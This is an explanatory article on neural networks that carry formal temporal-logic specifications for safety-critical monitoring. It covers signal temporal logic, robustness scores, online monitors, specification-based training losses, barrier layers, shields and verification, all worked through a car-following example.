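# Neural networks with built-in formal specifications for safety-critical monitoring

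## Specifications, runtime monitors and neural networks

A formal specification is a statement of how a system must behave, written in a language with fixed rules of meaning. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, called weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to combine the two so that a network can learn from data while at least part of its behaviour can still be checked against a specification. Much of this work concerns systems that change over time and can do harm when they fail, such as self-driving cars, robots that work near people, rotating machinery and medical devices.

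A car that automatically follows another must never get too close to it. Ideally, its makers would prove that it never will before anyone drives it. In *RTAMT*, which describes a monitoring tool for robots and other computer-controlled machines, Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) argue that current verification methods do not scale to systems this complex, making proof in advance very costly and sometimes impossible. They describe runtime assurance as an alternative. Engineers leave the unproven component in the system, monitor it while it runs, and switch to a safe fallback when something goes wrong, even if the fallback limits what the car can do.

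A runtime monitor is a program that reads the system's behaviour as it unfolds and reports whether a specification is satisfied, violated or not yet decided. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, contrast this with model checking, which examines every possible execution of a model of the system. A monitor examines only the current execution, so it needs no model and works on a black box, which is useful when the system is a neural network. However, it establishes nothing about executions that have not happened, and it only detects violations, so another component must respond to them, for example by braking.

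A hand-written rule such as "always keep at least 5 metres" gives a precise verdict. Anyone with the record of distances will reach the same answer and can point to the second at which the car broke the rule. But the rule needs distances as input, and a camera delivers pixels. A heart recording contains noise, and nobody can write down from first principles what a bearing sounds like a week before it fails. Networks learn such patterns from examples, but they have no built-in guarantee about the whole course of a behaviour. *Temporal Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Vannieuwenhuyze, Mimouni and Du Mouza, 2026), a survey of attempts to combine networks with logics of time, gives the example of a predicted driving path that respects the physics of the vehicle at every instant but still enters a forbidden zone after a given delay, a violation that checking the path one instant at a time would miss.

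### Signals, traces and temporal logic

A signal is a record of real-valued measurements over time. Bartocci et al. (2018) give the example of an aircraft in flight, whose location and velocity change continuously. A computer stores only samples of a signal, and monitoring tools often treat each value as constant until the next sample arrives. The rest of this section uses the gap between the two cars as its example, sampled once a second: 12, 9, 6, 4 and 7 metres at seconds 0 to 4.

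A trace records whether facts such as "brake on" or "door closed" are true at each step. Predicates, which are basic conditions on a signal at one moment, turn signals into traces. For example, "distance is at least 5 metres" turns the five readings into true, true, true, false, true.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, states rules about traces. Its formulas follow a short grammar:

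φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p stands for any basic fact, ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or". X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at the following step. φ U ψ ("until") holds at a step if ψ holds at that step or a later one and φ holds at every step until then. F φ ("eventually") abbreviates true U φ, and G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F¬φ. Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues illustrate the language with an operator who asks a control system to open a valve. The formula G(req → F ack) means that every request is eventually followed by a confirmation.

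Standard LTL describes infinite traces, but LTLf applies the same grammar to finite ones. In LTLf, "always" means up to and including the last step, and "next" is false at the last step because no step follows it.

Neither version has a clock or works directly with measured quantities. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, added both. They took part of an existing real-time logic, in which operators carry time intervals, and attached a mapping from real values to true-or-false facts. The result is now called signal temporal logic (STL):

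φ ::= f(x) ≥ c | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ U[a,b] φ

The function f computes some quantity from the signal x, the constant c is a threshold, ∧ means "and", and the interval [a,b] sets how far ahead to look. F[a,b] and G[a,b] are defined from "until" as before. The car's rule becomes G[0,4](distance ≥ 5), which means that the distance must be at least 5 throughout the next 4 seconds. Formulas can also be nested, as in a rule for an electronic circuit that Maler and Ničković give in a later paper. When a trigger rises, the absolute value of a signal x must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. In STL, the requirement after the trigger is F[0,600] G[0,300](|x| < 1).

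### Robustness

A gap of 4.99 metres and a gap of half a metre both break the car's rule, and a true-or-false verdict treats them alike. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, therefore proposed in 2009 to give formulas of a related real-time logic many possible values where there had been two. For STL the usual form of this idea assigns each formula a number, its robustness, whose sign gives the verdict and whose size gives the margin. The definition works from the inside of the formula outwards. Writing ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t:

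| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ c | f(x(t)) − c |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always in [a,b], φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b |
| eventually in [a,b], φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ until ψ, in [a,b] | the maximum, over t′ from t+a to t+b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t up to but excluding t′ |

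For the car, the predicate "distance at least 5" has margins of +7, +4, +1, −1 and +2 metres at seconds 0 to 4. "Always" takes the minimum, so the robustness of the whole rule is −1, the margin at second 3. The opposite rule, "eventually in [0,4], distance below 5", flips each sign and takes the maximum, which is +1, also at second 3.

"Until" takes more steps to score. In the same window, the rule "distance at least 8 until distance at most 7" has five possible switch times, and the formula takes the highest of their scores. Switching at second 2 scores +1, because the 6-metre reading is 1 metre inside the 7-metre limit and the earlier readings of 12 and 9 metres clear the 8-metre limit by at least 1 metre. Switching at second 3 scores −2, because the 6-metre reading at second 2 then falls 2 metres short of the 8-metre limit. The other switch times score −5, −2 and −4, so the rule scores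 +1.

The sign of a robustness value can serve as a verdict. According to *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), a positive value implies that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative value implies that the signal violates it. Conventions differ for zero. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats it as inconclusive, while *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) counts it as satisfaction. The second convention is a problem because the negation of a formula with robustness zero also has robustness zero, and the two cannot both hold.

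The size of the score also shows how robust the verdict is to measurement error. The car's rule scores −1, so no error of less than a metre in the readings could reverse the verdict. But the score is a minimum, so it reflects only the worst moment. A car that spent all five seconds at 4 metres would also score −1, although most people would call its driving worse.

### What a monitor can report before the end

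Suppose now that the monitor runs inside the car and has reached second 2, with readings of 12, 9 and 6 metres. The lowest margin is +1, so the car has not broken the rule so far. But the rule also covers seconds 3 and 4, which have not happened yet, so the monitor should report "not yet decided". Better sensors would not help, because the monitor can only get the remaining readings by waiting.

Deshmukh and colleagues turned this into a calculation. For each unseen moment their monitor assumes only that the predicate lies somewhere between its lowest and highest possible values, and it carries both bounds through the robustness rules. The outcome is an interval of values that the final robustness may still take. If the whole interval is positive, the signal will satisfy the formula whatever follows; if it is all negative, the violation is certain; if it straddles zero, the matter is open.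 Assume that the car's sensor reads from 0 to 100 metres, so that an unseen margin can be anything from −5 to +95:

| Second | Distance (metres) | Lowest margin so far | Final robustness still possible | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | +7 | −5 to +7 | not yet decided |
| 1 | 9 | +4 | −5 to +4 | not yet decided |
| 2 | 6 | +1 | −5 to +1 | not yet decided |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −5 to −1 | violated |
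| 4 | 7 | −1 | −1 | violated |

The monitor reports the violation at second 3, one second before the window closes. It could not have reported satisfaction that early, because an "always" rule can be violated until the window closes. An "eventually" rule can be confirmed as satisfied early, but a violation is certain only at the end of the window. Deshmukh and colleagues tested their method on industrial car models and on an automatic grader for an online course. Stopping each simulation once the verdict was certain saved 10 to 20 percent of simulation time in most experiments, with less than 1 percent added computation.

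Yamaguchi and colleagues built a simpler tool that waits until it has all the data that can affect the verdict. It uses the formula alone to compute a horizon, the furthest point in the future that can affect the verdict. A predicate has horizon 0, and each operator with interval [a,b] adds b, so the car's rule has horizon 4 and the circuit's requirement has horizon 600 + 300 = 900 time units. The tool then rewrites the formula as one about the past and evaluates it once the horizon has passed, which gives a single exact number. For the car, it gives that number at second 4, one second after an interval monitor would have raised the alarm.

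Bauer and colleagues addressed the same problem in LTL by using three truth values. Given the finite trace so far, a formula is false if no continuation could satisfy it, true if every continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise. Their example is the rule that nothing bad may happen before a program calls its initialisation function. A bad event before the call makes the rule permanently false, a call with no earlier bad event makes it permanently true, and until one of these occurs the verdict is inconclusive. They argue that two truth values are misleading in this setting, and the car example supports this. At second 2, LTLf would return "true" for "always at least 5 metres" based on the three facts seen so far. That is correct for those three seconds but does not establish whether the rule holds for all five.

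Bauer and colleagues also show how to compile any LTL formula into a small state machine that outputs "true", "false" or "inconclusive" after each step and reaches "true" or "false" as early as logically possible. Some formulas, such as G(req → F ack), stay inconclusive however long the trace runs, because a missing confirmation might still come and a new request might still go unanswered. Setting a deadline for the confirmation, as in STL, at least lets the monitor detect a violation. Some learned monitors keep the third value by using three-valued logic circuits.

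A trained network that is given the first three readings and outputs "violation ahead" may well be right, since the gap has shrunk by 3 metres a second. But later readings can prove this forecast wrong, whereas the verdict at second 3 is final.

### Why minimum and maximum trouble a trained network

Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. It computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss can also include robustness. If a network plans the car's distances and its plan has a robustness score of −1, training can treat the shortfall as an error and adjust the weights to raise the score.

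The minimum limits that push to one reading at a time, even in a signal with a thousand samples. In the planned distances 12, 9, 6, 4 and 7, a small change to any reading other than the 4 leaves the robustness at −1, so those four readings have a gradient of zero and give the network no training signal. Raising the 4 to 5.5 lifts the robustness to +0.5. Raising it to 6.5 makes the 6-metre reading at second 2 the new minimum, and the next correction applies to that reading. When two readings tie for the minimum, the gradient is not well defined.

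Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues show the same effect for "and". When two sub-formulas have values of 0.8 and 0.3, the minimum is 0.3, so the sub-formula at 0.8 gets a zero gradient and does not affect the update. These zeros accumulate in nested formulas. The usual remedy is smooth robustness, which replaces the minimum and maximum with functions that pass useful gradients but may change the formula's meaning.

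### Early translations of temporal rules into networks

The first researchers to combine temporal logic with neural networks began with rules and built networks to match. In 2003, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's *Reasoning about Time and Knowledge in Neural-Symbolic Learning Systems* gave an algorithm that turns if-then rules about time and knowledge into neurons. Each rule gets one hidden neuron, with an incoming connection from each of the rule's conditions and an outgoing connection to its conclusion. Activations run from −1 to 1, and a neuron counts as true when its activation is above a chosen level A.

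The weights make the hidden neuron behave as an "and". With k conditions, each on a connection of weight W, the algorithm sets the neuron's threshold at (1 + A)(k − 1)W/2. For k = 3 and A = 0.7, the threshold is 1.7W. Three true conditions contribute at least 2.1W, while two true conditions and one false one contribute at most 1.3W, so the neuron fires only when all three hold. Output neurons act as an "or" over the rules that share a conclusion. To represent time, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb made a copy of the network for every agent at every time step and connected each copy to the next.

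They tested their approach on the muddy children puzzle, in which children see each other's faces but not their own, and use rounds of "I don't know" answers to work out whether they are muddy. They proved that the translated networks compute the logical consequences of the rules. They left a large real-world study of learning to future work.

Copying a network for each time step is wasteful, so later versions used recurrent networks, which feed outputs back in as inputs at the next step. This suits temporal operators because many need only one step of memory. For example, "always in the past" holds for a fact now if it held one step ago and the fact holds now, so a single feedback connection can carry the earlier value. *A Connectionist Cognitive Model for Temporal Synchronisation and Learning* (Lamb, Borges and d'Avila Garcez, 2007) encodes both past and future operators this way and tests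 the networks on the dining philosophers, a standard problem in which neighbours at a table must share forks.

Networks that started with all the rules had a low error from the beginning. Those with some of the rules needed 80 passes through the training data on average to bring the error below 0.1, and those with none needed about 156. The comparison somewhat favors the rules, since the policy they encoded also generated the correct answers. However, the networks with some of the rules reached the lowest error, 0.016 compared with 0.032 for those with all of them, so training could improve on a literal translation of the rules.

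*Learning and Representing Temporal Knowledge in Recurrent Networks* (Borges, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2011) describes a method that translates rules into a neural network, trains the network, and extracts revised rules from it. The method was applied to a pump that drains a mine, with the LTL safety rule that the pump must never be on while methane is critical and the water is high. The original description of the pump broke this rule. A model checker produced a counterexample, a sequence of events that led to the forbidden state, and Borges and colleagues trained the network on the same sequence with the pump off at the end. They then extracted a new description from the network and ran the checker again. After three such counterexamples, the extracted description satisfied the safety rule.

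That is a success on a problem with three state variables, but the checker verified only the extracted rules, and the network itself could still differ from them. The rules came from feeding inputs to the network, recording its responses and discarding rare or uncertain transitions. Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues also note that in systems of this kind the number of neurons and connections could grow rapidly with the complexity of the rules, sometimes exponentially. The traces contained only true-or-false values, with no noisy signals or images.

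### Where the specification can sit

Later work often gave up exact translation, and its methods became more varied. Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues reviewed the literature from 1980 to 2025, selecting 91 articles from about 2,600 records. They sort methods by the direction of influence between logic and network. In logic-to-network methods, a formula guides or constrains the network. In network-to-logic methods, the network learns without such constraints, and researchers extract rules from it afterwards. Two-way methods do both, as the mine pump system did.

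Direction does not settle where in the finished system the formula sits, and this is where researchers disagree in practice. There are four main positions:

- **In the training loss.** Its supporters claim that a penalty for violations is enough to teach an ordinary network to respect the specification, with no change to its design.
- **In the network's structure.** If the neurons themselves compute "and", "or", "always" and "eventually", the argument goes, then the trained network is a formula that people can read and check.
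- **In a shared vector space.** Here the claim is that a network can place formulas and behaviours as points in one space, where distance reflects meaning, so that it can compare, search for and explain behaviours with ordinary numerical tools.
- **In exact logic over the network's outputs.** On this view the network should only recognise basic facts, such as "pedestrian ahead", and leave the verdict to a conventional monitor or filter.

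The survey's categories do not match these positions one to one. It classes penalties in the loss, constraints on the vector space, filters on the output and state machines built into the network as logic-to-network methods, but a network whose structure is a formula can also yield new rules after training, which makes it partly network-to-logic. The methods differ more sharply in their guarantees. Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues point out that a penalty in the loss offers no strict guarantee, because a network can break the rule and incur only a small penalty. Rules extracted after training describe a network without correcting it. Two-way methods can offer formal guarantees, but they require a great deal of computation and handle long time spans poorly. An output filter can block a forbidden action even when the network errs, provided that the facts it receives are true.

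## Training a network to satisfy a specification

Adding the specification to the training loss requires the fewest changes to an existing system. Engineers keep their current network, whether it is recurrent, a transformer or something simpler, and add one term to the loss, the number that training minimises. The finished network runs as fast as before because only training uses the formula. Training also has the whole signal available, so the formula always has a definite value, whereas a monitor that has seen only part of the signal may have to report "not yet decided". The extra term depends only on the formula and the network's output, so it needs no labelled examples, and the network can learn from a rule about situations for which nobody has recorded the right answer.

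In *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2020) built stlcg, a general tool for training a network to satisfy a specification. They wanted to add Signal Temporal Logic (STL) to existing gradient-based methods while changing those methods as little as possible.

### From a formula to a weight update

stlcg turns a formula into a computation graph, a diagram of simple operations in which the output of one feeds the next. For the car's rule, one operation subtracts 5 from each planned distance and another takes the minimum. Longer formulas stack more operations in the order of the grammar. Deep-learning software already represents neural networks as computation graphs, so the formula's graph attaches directly to the network's output. The software can then work backwards from the final number to each weight, multiplying the derivatives of the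 operations along the way.

In a nested formula such as "eventually, always φ", the outer operator needs the robustness of the inner one from every possible starting time. Each operation in stlcg outputs a list of values, one per starting time, which it computes by stepping backwards through the signal. The car's margins at seconds 0 to 4 are +7, +4, +1, −1 and +2. For "always from now on", stlcg starts with the +2 at second 4, replaces it with −1 at second 3, and keeps −1 back to second 0. Leung and colleagues prove that when the graph uses the exact minimum and maximum, it returns the robustness that STL defines.

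The loss then has two parts:

L = L₀ + γ · max(0, −ρ(f(x), φ))

L₀ is the loss for the original task, f(x) is the network's output for input x, and ρ is the robustness of that output under the formula φ. The weight γ sets how much violations count. An output that satisfies φ receives no penalty.

Suppose engineers train a network to imitate a recorded drive with gaps of 12, 9, 6, 4 and 7 metres, in which the driver broke the rule. L₀ is the sum of squared differences from the recording, and the network already reproduces the recording exactly. The engineers now add the penalty with γ = 1. One update goes as follows:

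1. The robustness of the network's plan is −1, so the penalty is 1 and the task loss is 0.
2. Raising the gap at second 3 slightly would lower the penalty by the same amount, so the gradient for that gap is −1. For the other four gaps it is zero.
3. Suppose that raising a certain weight by one unit raises the gap at second 3 by 2 metres and leaves the other gaps alone. The gradient for that weight is −1 × 2 = −2.
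4. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.2 and the gap by 0.4 metres, to 4.4.

The next update adds only 0.08 metres, because the task loss now pulls the gap back towards the recorded 4 metres. Training settles at 4.5 metres, where the two pulls balance, and the car still breaks the rule by half a metre. With γ at 2 or more, the gap would settle at 5 metres, exactly at the rule's limit, so Leung and colleagues also use a version with a safety margin, which in one planning example penalises any robustness below 0.05.

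With the exact minimum, the whole gradient goes to a single reading. A common smooth replacement for the minimum of x₁ to xₙ is −(1/β) · ln(Σ exp(−βxᵢ)), which gets closer to the true minimum as β increases. With β = 1, the car's margins give −1.18 instead of −1, but the gradient is spread across more readings, with 84 percent going to second 3, 11 percent to second 2 and 4 percent to second 4. Engineers often raise β during training so that early updates affect many readings and later ones use a more accurate value.

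### What stlcg and STLCG++ can do

Leung and colleagues tested the loss on three small problems with neural networks. In one, a network had to fit a noisy signal that was known to stay between 0.48 and 0.52 for a certain period. The noise pushed the data outside this band, and a network trained with the ordinary loss left the band too. With the penalty, at γ = 2, the network's output stayed within it.

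In another problem, a recurrent network read ten steps of a signal and predicted the next ten. The training data stopped there, but Leung and colleagues assumed the signal would eventually settle between 0.4 and 0.6 for at least a second. They let the network keep predicting past the end of the data and applied only the rule to the extra steps. Its long forecasts then settled in that range, while its short ones still matched the data. The third problem was to generate curves of three typical shapes. A network trained with the penalty learned all three, but the same network trained equally long without it did not.

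These results show that the gradient carries useful information. However, the signals were artificial, and Leung and colleagues only plotted example outputs. They did not measure how often the networks satisfied the formulas on new data.

Stepping backwards through a signal is slow because each step must wait for the previous one. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) instead copies the signal into a table with one column for each starting time, masks the entries outside the formula's interval, and takes the minimum of every column. A graphics processor can handle all the columns in parallel. For "always in the next 2 seconds", the unmasked margins in the car's first column are +7, +4 and +1, so the minimum is +1. In the second column they are +4, +1 and −1, so the minimum is −1.

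This cut computation time on a graphics processor by around 95 percent in one programming library and 85 percent in another, in tests on six formulas and signals of up to 512 steps. Its memory use grows with the square of the signal's length, or with the cube for "until". On an ordinary processor, one version took about nine times as long as stlcg on the "until" formula. Both tools assume evenly spaced samples. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction in *GradSTL*, a version with machine-checked proofs.

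STLCG++ can also train the time interval in a formula. In one example, a robot had to reach a goal and stay in a target region for part of its journey, and the software adjusted both the path and the interval for the stay. The interval started as 14 to 82 percent of the journey and ended as 37 to 84 percent, so the required stay shrank from 68 to 47 percent of the journey. This was reasonable because Kapoor and colleagues treated the original interval as a rough guess and rewarded longer stays. If the formula were a safety rule, training the interval would let the system meet the rule by weakening it.

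### Correcting a forecast: STLnet

Robustness measures a shortfall but leaves the network to find a better output. In 2020, Ma, Gao and colleagues, in *STLnet*, gave the network a complete corrected sequence to learn from. When a forecast breaks the formula, an algorithm finds the nearest sequence that satisfies it. Training then pulls the network towards both the recorded data and the correction:

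L = α · d(forecast, data) + (1 − α) · d(forecast, correction)

Here d is the distance between two sequences and α sets the balance. The design follows knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". In STLnet the teacher is the student's own forecast after correction.

The algorithm first rewrites the formula as a list of alternatives, each of which gives an allowed range for the reading at each moment. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with four readings, at seconds 0 to 3, that must always be at least 1 and must drop to 5 or below at second 1, 2 or 3. There are three alternatives, one for each second at which the drop could occur. Suppose the network forecasts 0, 6.1, 7.2 and 0.5. Every alternative requires raising the 0 and the 0.5 to 1, a total change of 1.5. A drop at second 3 requires no further change, while a drop at second 1 would add 1.1 to the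 total and a drop at second 2 would add 2.2. The algorithm chooses the smallest total change and returns 1, 6.1, 7.2 and 1.

The same procedure would change the car's plan to 12, 9, 6, 5 and 7 metres. It also avoids the weakness of the minimum, because if the car spent all five seconds at 4 metres, the correction would raise all five readings and each would contribute to the gradient.

But the list of alternatives can become very long. Suppose that at each of ten successive moments, some event must occur at one of the next five readings. Five choices at each moment give almost 10 million combinations before simplification. Ma and colleagues build the list only once, before training, and delete redundant entries. NeurIPS accepted *STLnet* (2020) and published its reviews, in which two reviewers still asked how the method would scale. Others objected that the paper compared the method only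 with a plain recurrent network, and that the teacher and student closely resembled an earlier method for ordinary logical rules. One argued that STL offers little beyond ordinary logic on short sequences with discrete steps.

The published paper tests two kinds of network: an LSTM, which is a recurrent network with a longer memory, and a transformer. Ma and colleagues generated six artificial data sets of 50,000 sequences, each with its own rule, and averaged the results over 25 runs. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that satisfied the rule, without any correction after training:

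| Data set | Ordinary LSTM | LSTM trained with STLnet | Ordinary transformer | Transformer trained with STLnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 98.3 | 27.8 | 89.5 |
| 2 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 87.7 | 53.0 | 60.7 |
| 4 | 56.7 | 83.1 | 0.4 | 51.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 75.6 | 8.9 | 50.2 |
| 6 | 59.5 | 61.9 | 20.1 | 20.3 |

Training with STLnet made a large difference to how well forecasts followed the rules on most of the six data sets, but almost none on the sixth, which covered unusual events with few training examples. Safety rules matter most in such cases. When Ma and colleagues also corrected the forecasts after training, they all satisfied the rules. The effect on accuracy was mixed. For the transformer, training with STLnet increased the forecasting error on three of the six data sets, but correcting its output on the sixth cut the error from 8.2 to 2.7.

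Ma and colleagues then tested STLnet on a year of hourly measurements of six air pollutants from 130 places in Beijing, with rules on plausible ranges, rates of change and correlations between places. STLnet raised the share of forecasts that satisfied the rules from about 20 percent to over 70 percent. For forecasts 5 steps ahead, the error was about the same as without STLnet. At 18 steps, where the data alone were least informative, the rules reduced the error from 162 to 132.

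Later work found smaller gains. *Formal Logic Enabled Personalized Federated Learning through Property Inference* (An, Johnson and Ma, 2024) reused the correction in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without sharing their data. Its system, FedSTL, derived a range of plausible values from each device's data and used that range as a rule for 24-hour forecasts of highway traffic in 15 US states. The trained networks satisfied these rules in 79 to 83 percent of cases, 1 to 3 percentage points more than networks trained with the standard federated method. FedSTL also grouped similar devices, so the rules may not account for all of this gain.

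Correction after training again raised satisfaction to 100 percent. It reduced the forecasting error for three kinds of recurrent network, but increased the transformer's error from 0.029 to 0.287. Moving a forecast into the required ranges would reduce its error if the true traffic volumes lay within them, so the tenfold increase suggests that the derived ranges did not fit the new data.

### Controllers trained on robustness

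A controller is a network that chooses actions such as steering and braking. The specification concerns the resulting motion, so training usually needs a model of the machine. The controller picks an action, the model computes the next state, and this repeats until the run is long enough to evaluate the formula. Software then computes the run's robustness and passes the gradient back through every step of the model to the controller's weights. *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control* (Meng and Fan, 2023) uses this method to train controllers on differentiable robustness.

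Satisfying some formulas also requires memory. A robot that must visit room A and then room B may reach the same corridor twice, and the correct turn depends on whether it has already been to A. A feedback controller cannot determine this from the current position alone. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Liu, Mehdipour and Belta, 2022) therefore uses recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next.

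When no differentiable model is available, the controller can instead learn by trial and error through reinforcement learning, with robustness as its reward. Because that reward depends on the whole run, some researchers add part of the recent trajectory to the controller's input, while others add flags that record which parts of the task are complete. *TGPO* (2025) compares its own method, which breaks the task into timed stages, with methods of both kinds and with gradient training.

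The comparison gave every rival method ten attempts from each starting state and kept the attempt with the highest robustness, while *TGPO* had a single attempt. That is a demanding test of *TGPO*, but it also makes the rivals' success rates hard to apply to a real machine, because a car on the road, unlike a simulated one, gets only one attempt. If a controller succeeds in 20 percent of independent attempts, the best of ten will succeed 89 percent of the time.

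In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues tested how much a robustness gradient can achieve without enforcement. They used a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it gradually until a plausible result remains. The model generated robot trajectories of 80 time steps in 200 rounds of noise removal. During these rounds, the robustness gradient nudged the trajectory towards satisfying the formula. They did not use the formula in training.

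Kapoor and colleagues tested two formulas on 128 trajectories each. Both required the robot to stay in one region for 10 steps and in another for 5. The first formula joined the two visits with "until", which sets their order, and 52.34 percent of the trajectories satisfied it. The second joined them with "and" but required the shorter visit to begin between steps 60 and 80, and 62.50 percent satisfied it. They state that such guidance gives no guarantee, and they give no success rate for the same model without guidance. The measured rates may be high enough for generating candidates that an exact monitor then checks, but they are far too low for driving a machine directly.

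### Why a penalty guarantees nothing

The main objection to all these methods is that a lower penalty on the training data does not prove that the network will satisfy the rule on other data. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways for a trained controller to fail. Training may stop at a local optimum that still breaks the rule. The controller may also satisfy the rule in every training run but break it from a new starting state or in a new environment.

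Averaging can also hide violations. If one plan in a thousand comes a metre too close and the rest obey the rule, the average penalty is only 0.001. An ordinary accuracy score may not reveal them either. In the survey introduced above, Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues argue that evaluations of networks that reason about time favour accuracy at single points and neglect consistency over whole trajectories.

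Supporters of specification losses largely accept this. Leung and colleagues write that their penalty encourages the network to violate the formula as little as possible but does not guarantee that the network will satisfy it. On this view, the penalty is meant to reduce violations, and something else must enforce the rule.

### Layers that permit only safe outputs

One way to enforce a rule is to design the network's last step so that its output always satisfies the rule. STLnet's correction does this for any forecast, including those from inputs unlike the training data, provided that the formula is satisfiable and its list of alternatives is small enough to search. The guarantee covers only the forecast. Changing a predicted gap from 4 metres to 5 does not change the actual gap, and it may hide a warning that the driver needed. For a plan, the guarantee extends to the car's actual motion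 only if the car can follow the plan.

Control barrier functions take the machine's motion into account. A barrier function b is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The controller must satisfy

rate of change of b + p · b ≥ 0

so that the machine may approach the edge only ever more slowly. For the car, b is the gap minus 5 metres, and it changes at the lead car's speed minus the follower's speed. The condition therefore limits the follower's speed to the lead car's speed plus p times (gap − 5). With p = 0.5 and a lead car at 20 metres per second, the limit is 22 at a gap of 9 metres, 20.5 at 6 metres and 20 at 5 metres. If the network proposes 24 at a gap of 9 metres, the layer outputs 22, the nearest permitted speed.

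When the controller sets acceleration instead of speed, the layer needs another condition of the same kind, because acceleration changes the gap only indirectly. A deadline requires a moving boundary. For "be within 2 metres of the charger at some time in the next 10 seconds", the permitted distance might shrink steadily to 2 metres by second 10.

BarrierNet, a network layer of this kind, solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted action. Gradients can pass through the solution, so training can adjust p as well as the proposed actions. This helps because a fixed p is often too restrictive. For example, at p = 0.1, the car at a gap of 9 metres could go no faster than 20.4 metres per second, although it has 4 metres to spare.

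Liu and colleagues build barriers from a signal temporal logic (STL) formula and use them during and after training. One network sets the initial parameters from the starting state, another proposes actions, and a third adjusts the barriers as the machine moves. If the machine starts in a safe state and its actions always meet the barrier conditions, its motion satisfies the formula, even from starting states not used in training.

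It depends on accurate equations of motion and on the controller knowing the machine's state. The formula also cannot contain "until", "or" or one temporal operator inside another, which rules out the circuit requirement "eventually, always" from the previous section. Chevallier and colleagues say that an earlier version of the method worked only with circular regions to reach or avoid.

Most importantly, a permitted action must exist. If the lead car suddenly slows to 10 metres per second at a gap of 6 metres, the follower's speed limit drops to 10.5, and no brakes can slow it from 20 to 10.5 instantly. Liu and colleagues therefore train on a score that combines robustness with how easily the conditions can be met within the machine's limits. In their simulations, the controller stayed highly robust when those limits were tight and clearly outperformed versions with fixed parameters. However,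 the earlier objection still partly applies, because training must produce barriers that remain achievable in new situations.

### Shields that replace unsafe actions

A shield is a separate program between the network and the machine. It checks each proposed action against a model of what could happen next. If the action could lead to a state from which a violation is unavoidable, the shield substitutes a safe action. The shield works with any kind of network, and engineers can retrain the network without changing the shield.

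A shield has to act well before a monitor would raise an alarm. Suppose the car is closing on the one ahead at 4 metres per second, and braking can reduce that speed by 4 metres per second every second. The car then needs 2 metres to stop closing, so to keep the gap from falling below 5 metres, the shield must brake by the time the gap is 7 metres. If it checks only once a second, the car may close another 4 metres between checks, so the shield must brake whenever a check finds a gap below 11 metres.

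A correctly built shield guarantees that the system never breaks the rule, however badly the network behaves. This guarantee holds only if the machine starts in a state from which safety is possible, the sensor readings are correct, and the model covers everything that may happen around the machine. The calculation above fails if the lead car brakes hard. Adding that possibility to the model makes the shield more cautious, and in dense traffic it might override the network most of the time.

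Liu and colleagues also warn that a network trained without a filter's corrections may keep proposing actions that the filter must change once engineers add it. The outcome then depends on the filter finding a permitted action each time. But if engineers strictly enforce the rule from the start of training, the untrained controller often reaches states with no permitted action, which ends training early. Training with a penalty first may therefore make a shield's task easier, though only the shield provides the guarantee.

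### Verification after training

Verification tries to prove, without changing the network, that it obeys the specification for every input in a given set. A simple method starts with a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each neuron can produce. If the final range for the car's smallest planned gap is 5.2 to 9 metres, the rule holds for every input in the set, including those that nobody has tested. This addresses the objection about new inputs and adds no computation at run time.

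The simple method can fail to prove things that are true. Suppose a network computes the smallest gap as 6 + h₁ − h₂, where two neurons h₁ and h₂ always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 2. The gap is then 6 metres. But a method that bounds each neuron separately gives a range of 4 to 8 and cannot confirm the rule. More exact methods track such connections, but the computation they need can grow very quickly with the size of the network. For a controller, the proof must also cover the machine's motion over many steps, and the errors in the ranges accumulate.

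When a proof fails because the network breaks the rule, the verifier may produce an input that shows the violation. Engineers can add that input to the training data and try again, much as in the mine pump study. A proof covers only the inputs that the engineers described. They can describe the inputs to a controller that reads speeds and distances by giving a range for each sensor, but for a controller that reads camera images, nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

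## Building a network that is itself a formula

Engineers can also build the network out of logical operators. One layer computes predicates, another computes "always" and "eventually", and another computes "and" and "or". After training, the parameters translate directly into a signal temporal logic (STL) formula, whereas penalties, shields and proofs all leave engineers with a network whose weights they cannot interpret.

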